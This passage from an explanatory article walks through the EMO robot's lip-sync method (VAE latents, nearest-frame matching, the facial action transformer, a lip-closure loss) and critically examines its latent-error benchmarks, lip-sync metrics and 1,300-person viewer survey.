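Hu's team instead used a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder reduces a picture to a list of 16 numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder tries to redraw the picture from that list.

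The decoder works only from the encoder's numbers, so training pushes the encoder to preserve whatever varies most between pictures. Because the head and camera are the same in every picture, that should mostly be the movement of the face. Nobody decides what each number means, and no single number has to correspond to something recognizable, such as how far the jaw has dropped.

Two penalties guide the training:

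VAE loss = a × reconstruction error + b × KL divergence

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original picture and the redrawn one. Minimizing it trains the encoder to keep useful detail. The constants a and b set the balance between the penalties, and the paper does not give their values.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the latent vectors in order. For each of the 16 numbers, the encoder produces a range with a centre μ and a spread σ. During training, the software draws a value at random from that range and passes it to the decoder. The KL divergence measures how far the range departs from a standard bell curve, which has a centre of 0 and a spread of 1. In its usual form, the penalty for one number is:

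KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is 0 for a range with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 for a range with μ = 2 and the same σ. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every picture its own tiny, isolated range, and the distance between two vectors might have little to do with how similar the faces look. The penalty makes the ranges overlap, so the decoder has to draw similar faces from similar numbers. EMO's software depends on this because it treats a short distance between two vectors as a sign that the faces look alike.

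### Why real and computer-made faces share one set of numbers

The team first trained the VAE on the 20,000 real frames, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of real frames and 5,173 computer-generated ones (about three minutes of video at 30 frames a second).

The fine-tuning matters because computer-made and real pictures differ in ways unrelated to lip shape. A computer-made mouth may be slightly blurred, for example. An encoder not trained on such pictures might give the blur too much weight and produce numbers unlike those for any sharp picture. A search for the nearest real face could then return one with similar blur but the wrong lip shape.

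It matters again when the robot speaks. According to the notes Hu and colleagues published with their data, the network that produces motor commands learned from real images, but its input during speech comes from computer-made video. If a real picture of an "ah" and a computer-made one have different sets of numbers, what the network learned from the first will not help it with the second.

Eva's results suggest how much the difference can reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues' inverse network chose the right position for a motor 76% of the time when given real pictures of the robot, but only 55% of the time with computer-made ones. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Hu and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for EMO, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the shared numbers closed.

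The team wanted the fine-tuned VAE to produce latent vectors close to those of the original, real-only version, so that the vectors stayed tied to the real face. They measured the distance between the two sets of vectors, but the loss they describe includes only the two penalties above. It is therefore unclear whether the training enforced this closeness or the team only checked it afterwards.

### Finding the nearest real face

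Once both kinds of picture have comparable numbers, the software can look for commands that suit speech. It takes the latent vector of a target frame, L′ₜ, and compares it with the vector Lᵢ of every real frame. The measure is Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 16 dimensions:

d(L′ₜ, Lᵢ) = ‖L′ₜ − Lᵢ‖₂

To calculate it, the software subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. It then picks the real frame m with the smallest distance and saves that frame's motor command, Aₘ:

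m = arg minᵢ d(L′ₜ, Lᵢ)

As an invented example, suppose each picture's latent vector has two numbers instead of 16. The target frame's vector is (0.8, 0.3), and the robot has recorded four real faces. Jaw height runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Real frame | Mouth | Latent vector | Jaw height | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lips closed | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| B | Half open | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.30 |
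| C | Wide open | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| D | Rounded | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.72 |

For frame C, the distance is √[(0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.3 − 0.2)²] = √0.02, or about 0.14. C is the nearest, so the software saves the command that produced it, including the jaw height of 0.2.

The search finds only commands that the real face has already carried out. If Wav2Lip draws a mouth that EMO can't make, the search returns the closest one in the collection, even if it isn't very close. The search also gives all 16 numbers equal weight, whereas a viewer may care far more about a small gap between lips that should be touching than about a larger change in the cheeks.

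### Noise and four rounds of practice

In the first round, the stored faces come from random movements, so even the best match for a speech shape may be poor. Hu's team therefore added Gaussian noise (random changes that are usually small and occasionally large) and repeated the matching.

The paper does not specify what the noise changes. The most natural reading is that the robot performs slightly altered versions of the matched commands while the camera records the results, and these new faces join the collection. In the example, one of several variations on frame C might have the latent vector (0.83, 0.27). This is only 0.04 from the target, so the variation would replace C as the best match in the next round.

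With each repetition, the robot practises more of the shapes it needs for speech and fewer grimaces it will never use. The team stopped after four rounds, which they found "satisfactory". They do not report the size of the noise or how much each round improved the matches.

It is also unclear how many frames each round contributed. The paper describes the 20,000 real frames as "distributed according to typical speech patterns", which suggests they include both the first random movements and the refined ones.

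### From separate matches to continuous movement

The software could drive the face by matching alone. For each target frame, it would find the nearest real frame and send that frame's command to the motors. But it would run each search without considering the ones before and after it.

Suppose the next target frame in the example is (0.68, 0.3). Frame B is now 0.18 away and frame C is 0.24 away, so the best match switches from C to B. The jaw would jump from 0.2 to 0.6 in a single frame, although the mouth in the target video had barely moved. If the following frame returned to (0.8, 0.3), the jaw would jump back, and viewers would see the mouth jitter.

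Eva's controller also moved the motors in steps. Its network chose one of five positions for each motor, spaced a quarter of the full range apart. A motor following a smooth movement from 0.3 to 0.6 would have stayed at 0.25 and then jumped to 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because the motors had to turn by a certain amount before the face moved clearly and steadily. It suited a robot that copied expressions, but it would work poorly for a talking mouth.

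For EMO, the team trained a network called the facial action transformer, or FAT, to produce continuous motor positions. It takes two past commands and two successive latent vectors, and predicts two commands:

(Âₜ, Âₜ₊₁) = FAT(Aₜ₋₂, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ, Lₜ₊₁)

The hats mark predictions. Like the VAE, the FAT has an encoder and a decoder, but they do different jobs from the VAE's. The encoder processes the past commands, which indicate where the motors should be now. The decoder combines the result with the latent vectors for the current and next frames, which describe where the face should go. The network also receives markers for the order of its inputs, because a transformer can't otherwise distinguish an earlier command from a later one.

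This design should reduce jitter. The FAT can produce positions between those in the recordings, such as a jaw height of 0.3 when the nearest recorded frames have 0.2 and 0.6. The past commands make a sudden jump less likely, because jumps would be rare in recordings of continuous movement. They may also help when two different commands produce similar faces, since the FAT can learn to favour the one closer to the motors' current positions.

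Programs that animate on-screen faces usually reduce jitter through the training penalty instead. *Learning Phonetic Context-Dependent Viseme for Enhancing Speech-Driven 3D Facial Animation* (2025) explains that a network can produce jittery output if its only penalty compares each frame separately with the correct one. Suppose a jaw should stay at 0.50 for four frames. Predicting 0.55 every time gives the same average error as alternating between 0.55 and 0.45, but only the alternating prediction makes the jaw shake. The usual remedy is to add a velocity loss, which compares the predicted change between frames with the correct change. The penalty Hu and colleagues describe for the FAT has no such term, so any smoothness has to come from the network's inputs and the recordings.

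Some evidence suggests that a learned network beats a lookup. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on the same computer-made pictures of Eva. The network chose the right motor position 55% of the time, compared with 46% for a search that picked the stored face with the nearest landmarks (points marking features such as the lips and eyes). That test scored single images and could not measure jitter. The 2026 study did not test latent matching without the FAT, so it can't show how much of the robot's performance comes from the transformer and how much from the 16 numbers.

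Using past commands also carries a risk, because a mistake in one command during speech becomes part of the input for the next. In *Imitator*, Thambiraja, Habibie and colleagues (2023) prepared their animation network for this by training it on its own earlier outputs, including mistakes, instead of always supplying the correct ones. Hu and colleagues do not say which method they used.

### Playing the recordings backwards

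The team trained the FAT on the 20,000 real frames, each paired with its latent vector and motor command. They doubled the set to 40,000 by adding the same frames in reverse order. A recording of the lips closing shows them opening when played backwards, so the network gets an example of both.

Reversing a recording doesn't require the robot to move again, but it adds no new mouth shapes. It is also slightly unrealistic, because the face appears to move before the command arrives, whereas a real face lags behind its motors. The error is probably small for slow movements and larger for fast ones.

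### A penalty for lips left open

Training compares the FAT's predicted commands with those that produced the real frames. The main penalty is the mean absolute error, or MAE, which is the average size of the difference:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |Aₜ − Âₜ|

This treats all errors of the same size alike, but viewers notice some more than others. Websdale, Taylor and Milner tested an animated face in *Speaker-independent Speech Animation using Perceptual Loss Functions and Synthetic Data* and found that the poor results were especially noticeable on /b/, /p/ and /m/. Thambiraja and colleagues explain that training on average error teaches a network to produce an averaged expression, so the lips do not close properly.

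Hu's team therefore added a closure loss, with a constant λ to control its influence:

Total loss = MAE + λ × closure loss

The closure loss covers three of the robot's actuators. Number 0 moves the upper lip, number 1 the lower lip and number 4 the jaw:

Closure loss = k₀ Σ max(0, Âₜ,₀ − Aₜ,₀) + k₁ Σ max(0, Aₜ,₁ − Âₜ,₁) + k₂ Σ max(0, Aₜ,₄ − Âₜ,₄)

The constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ set the weight of each part. The function "max" takes the larger of the two values in brackets, so a negative difference counts as zero. The signs make sense if a larger number moves each part upwards. The formula then penalizes an upper lip that is too high and a lower lip or jaw that is too low, each of which leaves the mouth too open.

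With invented positions and all three constants set to 1, the penalty works like this:

| Part | Correct position | Too open: prediction | Closure penalty | Too closed: prediction | Closure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lower lip | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Jaw | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.10, and the MAE weights them all equally. But the open mouth gets an extra penalty of 0.30, while the mouth that presses too hard gets none. This makes sense for an /m/, because soft lips can absorb a little extra pressure, but a gap is easy to see.

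As printed, the term adds up errors over every frame, whatever the sound, although Hu and colleagues present it as a way to close the lips fully on /b/, /p/ and /m/. The FAT receives no phonemes, and random movements have none to label, so the formula cannot single out those three consonants.

The closure loss could therefore affect open vowels too. Suppose the FAT can barely distinguish three recorded frames, but the lower lip's position was 0.2 in one, 0.5 in another and 0.8 in the third. With MAE alone, the best single prediction is the middle value, 0.5. If the closure loss makes the penalty for placing the lip too low three times the penalty for placing it too high, a prediction of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.3 for the first frame and 0.9 for the third, or 1.2 in total. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.6 for the first frame and 0.3 for the second, or 0.9 in total. The network can therefore reduce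 its total penalty by raising the lip, even if the mouth should be open.

The paper does not give λ or the other constants that determine how strong this effect is in EMO. It also does not compare the robot's performance with and without the closure loss.

*Imitator* avoids the problem by adding a lip-contact loss only around bilabials (/m/, /b/ and /p/). Thambiraja and colleagues aligned a transcript with the audio to find each of these sounds, searched just before it for the moment when the speaker's lips were closest together, and applied the loss around that moment. This method needs recordings of real speech, though, which EMO's babbling doesn't include.

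### From "ma" to a moving mouth

To mouth the syllable "ma" after training, EMO follows a target video in which its lips are together for the /m/ and then open for the "ah". The VAE's encoder turns each frame into 16 numbers. The FAT now supplies the motor commands, so the search for the nearest real face is no longer used.

Its output might look like this, again with invented numbers and with higher values meaning higher positions:

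| Frame | Target picture | Upper lip | Lower lip | Jaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lips together | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Lips together | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Lips starting to part | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Mouth half open | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Mouth open for "ah" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The FAT produces the commands for frames 3 and 4 from the commands for frames 1 and 2, which held the lips together, and the latent vectors for frames 3 and 4, which describe the lips parting. The new commands start moving the lips from the closed position, then move them by a larger amount. The motors turn, the linkages lift the upper lip and lower the other parts, and the silicone moves with them while the loudspeaker plays the syllable.

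At 30 frames a second, the jaw has a tenth of a second to drop from 0.90 to 0.25. The method that Hu and colleagues describe has no way to detect whether it falls behind. The FAT receives the commands it has already issued, not the positions the face has reached, and no camera monitors the mouth during speech, so the next command goes out without correcting for any lag.

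## How closely did the lips follow their target?

Hu and colleagues tested EMO's lip movements by filming it speaking English. They judged single words by eye. For three longer passages, they measured how much the robot's face differed from the target video.

### Twenty-six words

The team chose six groups of words, each for a different difficulty:

| Words | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Mama, papa, grandma, grandpa, brother, sister | Closing the lips, sometimes twice in quick succession |
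| But, between, beyond, blue | Closing the lips, then forming a short or long vowel |
| Mat, hat, at, cat | Ending abruptly |
| Father, spa, car, far | Holding a mouth shape through a long vowel |
| Boy, bat, map, pat | Changing rapidly between closed and open lips |
| Choose, jeep, chop, jump | Showing the teeth for "ch" and "j" |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the robot closed its lips accurately, held long vowels without jitter and changed shape "without visible lags or abrupt changes". Their evidence is a video and a figure that compares frames of the robot's real face with frames of the target. The paper gives no error value for any word and reports no independent ratings. Each word had a target video too, so the team could have scored the words in the same way as the longer passages.

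The written rationale contains several slips. It refers to "12 representative words", but the list has 26. It also treats /t/, a tongue sound, as one that closes the lips. *PVSync* (Stephen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring lip-sync, groups sounds by appearance and puts /t/ with /s/ and /l/, and only /p/, /b/ and /m/ in the closed-lip group. Hu and colleagues also write that "spa" involves lip rounding, but most English speakers say its "ah" with the lips open and unrounded.

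These slips could affect how viewers judge the robot's movements. A viewer who expected closed lips at the end of "cat" would mark a correct movement as a mistake.

The list covers lip closures best, with /p/, /b/ or /m/ in 18 of the 26 words. But /f/ appears only in "father" and "far", and /v/ does not appear at all. The /w/ sound appears only in "between", although Lipson has named "W" as one of the robot's difficult sounds. Single words are also easier than conversation because the mouth can rest before and after each one.

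### Three passages about being a machine

For the second test, ChatGPT wrote three "test sentences", which are actually passages of two to four sentences each. In them, an AI discusses its programming, its lack of feelings and its usefulness. The videos contain 327, 702 and 444 frames, about 49 seconds in total at 30 frames a second.

The team made a target video for each passage and filmed EMO performing it. The VAE's encoder then reduced every frame of both videos to 16 numbers. The latent error is the mean squared difference between the two sets of numbers. For a single frame, it is:

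Latent error = (1/16) Σ (L′ₖ − Lₖ)²

Here L′ₖ is one of the 16 numbers for the target and Lₖ is the corresponding number for the real face. A perfect match scores 0. If every number were off by 0.1, the error would be 0.01, and if they were all off by 0.8, it would be 0.64.

Hu and colleagues compared EMO's normal performance with five alternatives:

- The amplitude baseline opened the jaw wider as the sound grew louder.
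- The landmark baseline used MediaPipe, a program that marks points on a face, to find the lips in each target frame. It then chose the stored picture of EMO with the most similar lip outline.
- Random selection used motor commands picked at random from the robot's recordings.
- The last two introduced a timing error of 0.033 seconds (one frame) or 0.5 seconds between the robot's video and the target.

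| Method | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Landmark baseline | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random selection | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Amplitude baseline | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

*Mean latent error; lower is better.*

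EMO's method was consistent and had the lowest error in all three passages. Its worst frame had an error of 0.054, far below the average for the landmark, random or amplitude methods. This is good evidence that the robot's physical face can follow a target video closely, despite the pull of the skin and the limits of the motors.

The amplitude baseline's mean squared error was 45 to 65 times as large as EMO's, but squaring exaggerates such gaps. The square root of each mean gives the typical distance from the target, and by that measure the amplitude baseline was about seven or eight times as far off as EMO.

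Hu and colleagues attribute the landmark baseline's poor result to missing detail. A lip outline can look much the same whether or not the teeth show, and seeing whether they show helps to distinguish an /f/ from an "ah". The detector may also have misplaced some points. Prajwal and colleagues found that lip landmarks can be quite inaccurate on computer-generated faces, and every target in this test was computer-generated.

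### What one late frame does to the score

A one-frame delay multiplied the error by 3.5 to 4.8. This shows that the measure depends on timing as well as on whether the robot makes the right general shapes. It also suggests that EMO's normal error was smaller than the target's change from one frame to the next.

That is impressive for a physical face, but Hu and colleagues do not explain how they aligned the robot's video with the target video. If they shifted one video in time until the two matched best, they would have removed any constant delay between the loudspeaker and the lips. The score would then measure how well the robot reproduced the pattern of movement, but not whether the movement started on time.

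One passage of the paper twice gives the shorter shift as 0.33 seconds and says that even this causes noticeable errors. The table and the test description both give 0.033 seconds, so 0.33 appears to be a misprint. The difference matters because 0.33 seconds is ten frames, a delay few viewers would overlook.

Viewers might well overlook a shift of one frame. Prajwal and colleagues put the smallest mismatch that viewers can recognize at about 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. If that is right, a shift too short to notice can make the latent error several times larger.

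A half-second delay would make the robot look badly dubbed, yet the delayed performance scored better than the landmark baseline in every passage. The delayed lips still make well-formed speech shapes, and some of these happen to resemble the shapes the target is making half a second later.

### Why the moving jaw scored worse than random commands

The amplitude baseline came last in all three passages, behind random commands unrelated to the speech. Hu and colleagues explain that the random commands came from 20,000 recorded frames that already contained many speech-like shapes. Those frames used the whole mouth, while the amplitude baseline moved only the jaw and could not round the lips or pull back their corners.

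The range of scores fits this explanation. Random selection's frames ranged from about 0.03, which is close to the target, to 2.73, which is far from it. The amplitude baseline never missed by quite that much, but its best frame, at 0.16, was worse than EMO's worst. Most of the mouth stayed fixed in place, so some part of it was probably wrong in nearly every frame.

The jaw's settings may also have added to the error. The paper does not report how far the jaw opened for a given loudness, or whether anyone adjusted this to suit the target videos. A jaw that opened too wide throughout would have raised the error, and an engineer could fix that without machine learning.

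Random movements had a lower latent error than the amplitude baseline, but they don't necessarily look better. Latent error compares each frame with its target separately, so it doesn't directly penalize a mouth for jumping between unrelated shapes. The amplitude baseline at least moves the jaw in time with the voice. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on another robot, the amplitude baseline again had a higher latent error than random selection, but viewers rated it slightly better. In Hu and colleagues' viewer survey, more people chose the amplitude baseline than the landmark baseline, which also reverses their order in the table.

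The measure therefore does not reliably show which of two bad methods looks worse. Its result for EMO's method is easier to trust, since viewers in both studies also preferred that method to the simple alternatives.

### What a low latent error can hide

Latent error measures how closely EMO copies the target video, even where the video is wrong. Suppose Wav2Lip draws the lips slightly apart on the /b/ in "boy". A robot that copied the gap exactly would have an error of 0, while a robot that closed its lips properly would have a higher error. The test therefore can't show whether the video looks like a person speaking.

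The viewers in Prajwal and colleagues' study rated Wav2Lip's synchronization at about 4 out of 5, which suggests that EMO's targets were reasonable. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (Quignon, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt them. It compared 17 programs that make videos of talking faces, and Wav2Lip had the lowest overall score. Wav2Lip's lowest marks were for head and eyebrow movement, which matter little here because EMO needs only the mouth from it. But it also came last for lip-sync, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 matches real video. That lip-sync score compares how wide the mouth opens with how loud the voice is, so it is a poor measure of lip shape, and the viewers' ratings are better evidence.

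A second weakness is that the team scored the robot by comparing latent vectors, which EMO's software also uses to choose commands. The landmark and amplitude baselines work from other information, so the measure favors EMO's method.

The overlap could also hide mistakes. An encoder that compresses an image into 16 numbers has to discard some detail. If it discards a narrow gap between the lips, the FAT has no information for closing it, and the latent error does not rise when the gap appears. Hu and colleagues could have checked for this by measuring the distance between the lips in the video, but they report no such measurement.

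Averaging can hide brief mistakes even when the encoder detects them. Suppose a passage has 100 frames with an average error of 0.0136, and the lips then fail to close on one /b/, adding 0.04 to the error in each of three frames. The average rises only to 0.0148, and EMO still comes first by a wide margin, although a viewer might remember that /b/ more than anything else in the passage.

The paper reports the highest error in each passage but not the sound on which it occurred, so readers can't tell whether these errors fell on closures, rounded sounds or sounds where they would be less noticeable. It also reports no repeat performances, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if EMO spoke the same words again.

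Hu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying the system needs a better loss function that captures the kind of match "that matters most to humans". They write in the supplement that no established metric exists for the quality of lip movements.

### Scoring the lips against the sound

Researchers widely use two standard scores for synchronization in videos of talking faces, LSE-D ("lip-sync error – distance") and LSE-C ("lip-sync error – confidence"), although both have serious faults.

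Both scores rely on SyncNet, a network that detects whether sound and lip movements match. Chung and Zisserman trained it on unlabelled video in *Out of time*. Like Wav2Lip's judge, it turns mouth frames and sound into two lists of numbers, but it measures the distance between the lists, which should be small when sound and picture match.

To score a video, the software shifts the sound earlier and later and measures the average distance between the lists each time. LSE-D is the smallest distance it finds, so lower is better. LSE-C is the median distance minus the smallest, so higher is better. Two invented clips show the difference:

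| Shift in the sound | Clip A: distance | Clip B: distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 frames earlier | 14 | 14.1 |
| 1 frame earlier | 12 | 14.0 |
| None | 8 | 13.5 |
| 1 frame later | 13 | 14.0 |
| 2 frames later | 15 | 14.2 |
| **LSE-D** | **8** | **13.5** |
| **LSE-C** | **13 − 8 = 5** | **14.0 − 13.5 = 0.5** |

In clip A, the lips fit the sound much better with one start time for the sound than with any other. In clip B, the fit is about equally poor whenever the sound starts, as it might be if the mouth opened and closed independently of the words.

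For EMO, the main benefit would have been comparing the lips directly with the sound instead of with the video Wav2Lip generated from it. The time shift that gives the smallest distance would also have shown whether the lips moved ahead of the sound from the loudspeaker or behind it. The team would have needed to report that shift separately, because LSE-D and LSE-C ignore a constant delay.

The scores also put robots and people on the same scale, which latent error can't do. Zhang and colleagues used them for their automatically designed robot faces, as did Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *SingingBot*, a paper on a singing robot with 29 facial motors.

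| Video | LSE-D (lower is better) | LSE-C (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, in three collections: Prajwal and colleagues | 6.7–7.0 | 6.9–7.8 |
| Talking robot: Zhang and colleagues | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| The same team's nearest-landmark method | 15.6 | 0.3 |
| Singing robot: Xu and colleagues | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| The same team's random commands | 14.9 | 0.2 |

The teams used different recordings, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between robots and people is large. SyncNet may be less reliable on a silicone face, which could explain some of that gap. There is no equivalent figure for EMO.

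These scores would not have settled how good EMO's lips look. In *A Comparative Study of Perceptual Quality Metrics for Audio-driven Talking Head Videos*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people to choose the better-synchronized video in pairs made by four programs. When the viewers had a clear favourite, LSE-D rankings matched only 28% of their votes on average and LSE-C rankings matched 23%, while guessing would have matched half. A simple measure of the distance between lip landmarks in each video and those in a real recording matched 76%.

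That last result offers some support for Hu and colleagues' decision to use a reference video. In the 2024 study, however, the reference was a real person speaking, so copying it closely meant moving like a person.

Stephen and colleagues also found LSE-C weak in more recent work. They had 180 people rate clips from 13 programs after correcting any constant delay. The correlation between the programs' order in those ratings and their order by LSE-C was 0.34, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. With the delays corrected, people were judging mouth shapes more than timing, which is a hard test for a score designed around timing.

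Quignon and colleagues' own method, which scores each phoneme separately and counts the bad ones, reached 0.83. In one example, it flagged the /p/ in "play" because the lips never closed. This kind of score would suit EMO's word test well because it could show how often the lips closed when they should have, but the method appeared nine months after the EMO paper. Quignon and colleagues also report that SyncNet scores change with the cropping of the mouth and the brightness of the picture, so the EMO team would have had to film every method in the same way to compare their scores.

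### The missing comparison with rules

The method beat all five alternatives it was compared with, which supports the paper's claim that it outperforms "simple heuristics". But none of the five assigns a mouth shape to each phoneme, as older rule-based systems do, so the results don't show whether the method would beat a carefully built set of rules.

The team had most of what it needed to test a controller that moved the mouth between stored shapes. EMO could already form the 12 visemes, and the text of each passage was known in advance. Software can use a transcript to find when each phoneme starts and ends in a recording, as Stephen and colleagues did. The controller could then have moved smoothly from one viseme to the next, with extra rules for sounds that affect their neighbours.

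Latent error would have been an unfair basis for the comparison. A rule might close the lips perfectly on an /m/ but shape the corners of the mouth differently from Wav2Lip, and that difference would count as an error. Viewers' judgments, or a score based on the sound, would have been a better test.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome is hard to predict. Animators set the robot's motors by hand to match key facial expressions, and software blended these settings to follow an animated singer. When this system and a learned network both used facial movements from the same animation program, the learned network did slightly better, with an LSE-D of 12.4 against 13.1. The handmade system's score improved to 11.1 with movements from a more realistic video generator. The team did not try the learned network with the better source, and their handmade settings correspond to facial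 expressions instead of phonemes. Still, changing the source made more difference than replacing the handmade settings with a learned network.

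## Did viewers judge the lips well synchronized?

Viewers judged the robot's lips better synchronized with EMO's method than with two simpler ones, but Hu and colleagues did not ask them whether the lips were well synchronized. The researchers recruited 1,300 people online and showed each of them three videos of the robot speaking the same words, one for each method. EMO's method received 812 choices (62.5%); the amplitude baseline, which moves only the jaw, received 301 (23.2%); and the landmark baseline, which matches lip outlines, received 187 (14.4%).

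### What each person saw

The team cut the three English passages from the latent-error test into 13 clips of two to seven seconds. 100 people judged each clip, which played five times in a row. The team filmed the robot with its head turned about 30 degrees from the camera, because an angled view shows the lips pushing forward as well as opening.

Four videos played on the screen at once. A computer-made reference video of EMO's face speaking the clip was at the top, and the three videos of the real robot were below it. People could replay the videos before choosing.

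Each person judged only one clip. This suits the statistical tests, which assume independent choices, and keeps anyone's unusual taste from counting twice. It also meant everyone was new to a fairly demanding task, since viewers had to look back and forth a lot to compare four moving mouths.

The reference videos came from Heygem, a Windows program that clones a person's appearance and voice to make videos of the clone speaking. Its developer, Duix, now lists it as Duix-Avatar. Heygem is a different product from HeyGen, a commercial lip-sync service that *Beyond Lip Sync* (Tang, 2026) tested alongside Wav2Lip.

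The timing may explain why the team used Heygem here and Wav2Lip elsewhere. Hu and colleagues submitted the paper on 7 March 2025, but the supplement mentions a Heygem release from 2 April, so they probably added the survey, or at least finished writing it up, while revising the paper.

It is unclear whether EMO's method was copying the same Heygem videos that viewers used as their guide. If so, it would have had an advantage over the amplitude baseline, which works from sound alone. If its target videos came from Wav2Lip instead, the Heygem videos were a more independent check.

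### How strong was the preference?

If people had no preference, each method would get about a third of the 1,300 choices, or 433.3. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts (O) are from the expected ones (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

| Method | Chosen | Expected | Difference | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 812 | 433.3 | +378.7 | 330.9 |
| Amplitude baseline | 301 | 433.3 | −132.3 | 40.4 |
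| Landmark baseline | 187 | 433.3 | −246.3 | 140.0 |
| **Total** | **1,300** | **1,300** | | **511.3** |

With three options, chance alone produces a value above 6 only about 5% of the time. A value of 511 effectively rules out chance.

That is a low bar with so many people, though. A split of 38%, 31% and 31% would also have passed the test, so the size of the preference matters more. Cohen's *w* measures it without rewarding a large sample:

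w = √(χ² / N) = √(511.34 / 1,300) = 0.63

By convention, 0.5 or more counts as a large effect. Hu and colleagues also report a Cramér's *V* of 0.44. This measure rescales the same result so that 1 would mean everyone had chosen the same method.

For comparisons between two methods, they use Cohen's *h*, the gap between two shares after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

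This gives 1.82 − 1.00 = 0.82 for EMO's method against the amplitude baseline and 1.82 − 0.78 = 1.04 against the landmark baseline. Both count as large because they are above 0.8. Among people who chose either EMO's method or the amplitude baseline, 73% chose EMO's method. Against the landmark baseline, the share was 81%.

EMO's method also came first in all 13 clips, with 54% to 72% of the choices. If the three methods were equally good, the chance of one particular method winning every clip would be (1/3)¹³, or about 1 in 1.6 million. The 1,300 people judged only 13 short clips from three passages, but one or two lucky performances could not have produced wins in all of them.

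### What the question left out

Hu and colleagues describe the question in two ways. According to the supplement's text, people had to choose the robot video whose lip movements most closely matched the reference in quality and timing. According to the caption of a screenshot, the on-screen question was which version's lip synchronization was "most accurate with the audio".

These questions could have different answers. If the reference video's lips moved slightly late, a robot that copied the delay would match the reference best, but not the sound. Viewers presumably answered the question on the screen, but because the reference was directly above the three candidates, many may have looked for the closest copy.

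Viewers weren't asked in either version whether the robot looked real, and they saw no human face for comparison. Someone who thought all three videos looked terrible still had to choose one. So 62.5% is the share who thought EMO's method was the best of the three. The share who found its lips convincing could be much higher or lower.

The researchers anticipate some of this criticism. They aimed mainly to improve on simple methods. They say that asking non-experts to judge a robot's lips without a reference led to "ambiguous or inconsistent interpretations", because a robot's face differs from a person's in shape and appearance. They describe the reference as a consistent benchmark, not a perfect standard, and suggest future surveys of experts and surveys without a reference.

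Results from Strathearn and Ma support their concern about vague questions. In their study, 50 people watched videos of 11 humanoid robots and rated from 1 to 10 how human each robot's mouth looked. Geminoid DK, a Japanese android, got the highest average, 7.3, although Strathearn and Ma found only 15% of its lip positions correct. Hanson Robotics' Sophia had 71% correct but averaged 4.8. People who rate a mouth's overall appearance may be responding mostly to the skin, the teeth or the rest of the face.

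A more specific question could reduce this problem without a reference video. Xu and colleagues had people rate a singing robot's realism, emotion and lip-sync separately, and they shuffled the order of the methods. In *Morpheus*, people scored the robot's clips against recordings of humans. Adding either kind of rating to the EMO survey would have helped show whether viewers thought the lips were good, and not only which they thought were best.

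### Men and women answered differently

The supplement breaks the choices down by gender but does not discuss the large difference it shows:

| Method | Women (703) | Men (595) |
|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 384 (54.6%) | 426 (71.6%) |
| Amplitude baseline | 183 (26.0%) | 118 (19.8%) |
| Landmark baseline | 136 (19.3%) | 51 (8.6%) |

Two more people gave their gender as "other", and both chose EMO's method.

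The gap between men and women for EMO's method is 17 percentage points. With groups this large, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 points, so there is probably another explanation. Men and women may really have judged the lips differently. The two groups may also have differed in some other way, such as the devices they used or their familiarity with English, but the supplement reports only gender and age.

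Careless answers could also explain the difference between women and men. If 44% of the women's answers were random clicks and the rest followed the same pattern as the men's, the women's split would be 54.8%, 25.8% and 19.5%, within a quarter of a percentage point of what the survey found. Women need not have been less careful than men for this to happen, because the survey asked for gender first, and people rushing through a form may click the first answer. If that answer was "female", careless people of both sexes would be counted as women. This is only a guess, since a weaker preference among attentive women would also fit the numbers.

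Careless answers are common enough in online surveys that researchers often check for them. Serrano and Musialski (2026), in *The Shape of Speech*, studied how people judge animated lips and included one pair of videos in which one face's movements clearly did not match the sound. They discarded 26 of 123 sessions (21%) because the participant scored the matching face too low. Hu and colleagues mention no such check.

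Random clicks would probably have made EMO's method look less popular than it was, because they pull every share towards a third. Careless clicks could have made it look more popular if its video always appeared in the same position on the screen and people tended to click there. Shuffling the three videos would have prevented this, but the supplement does not say whether the team did so.

The sample was also young. Of the 1,300 people, 1,279 were 45 or younger, 19 were between 46 and 60, and two were over 60, although Hu and colleagues describe the sample as having "balanced representation across genders and age groups". Two people over 60 are too few to show what the likely users of an elder-care robot would think.

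### Did some sounds help EMO more than others?

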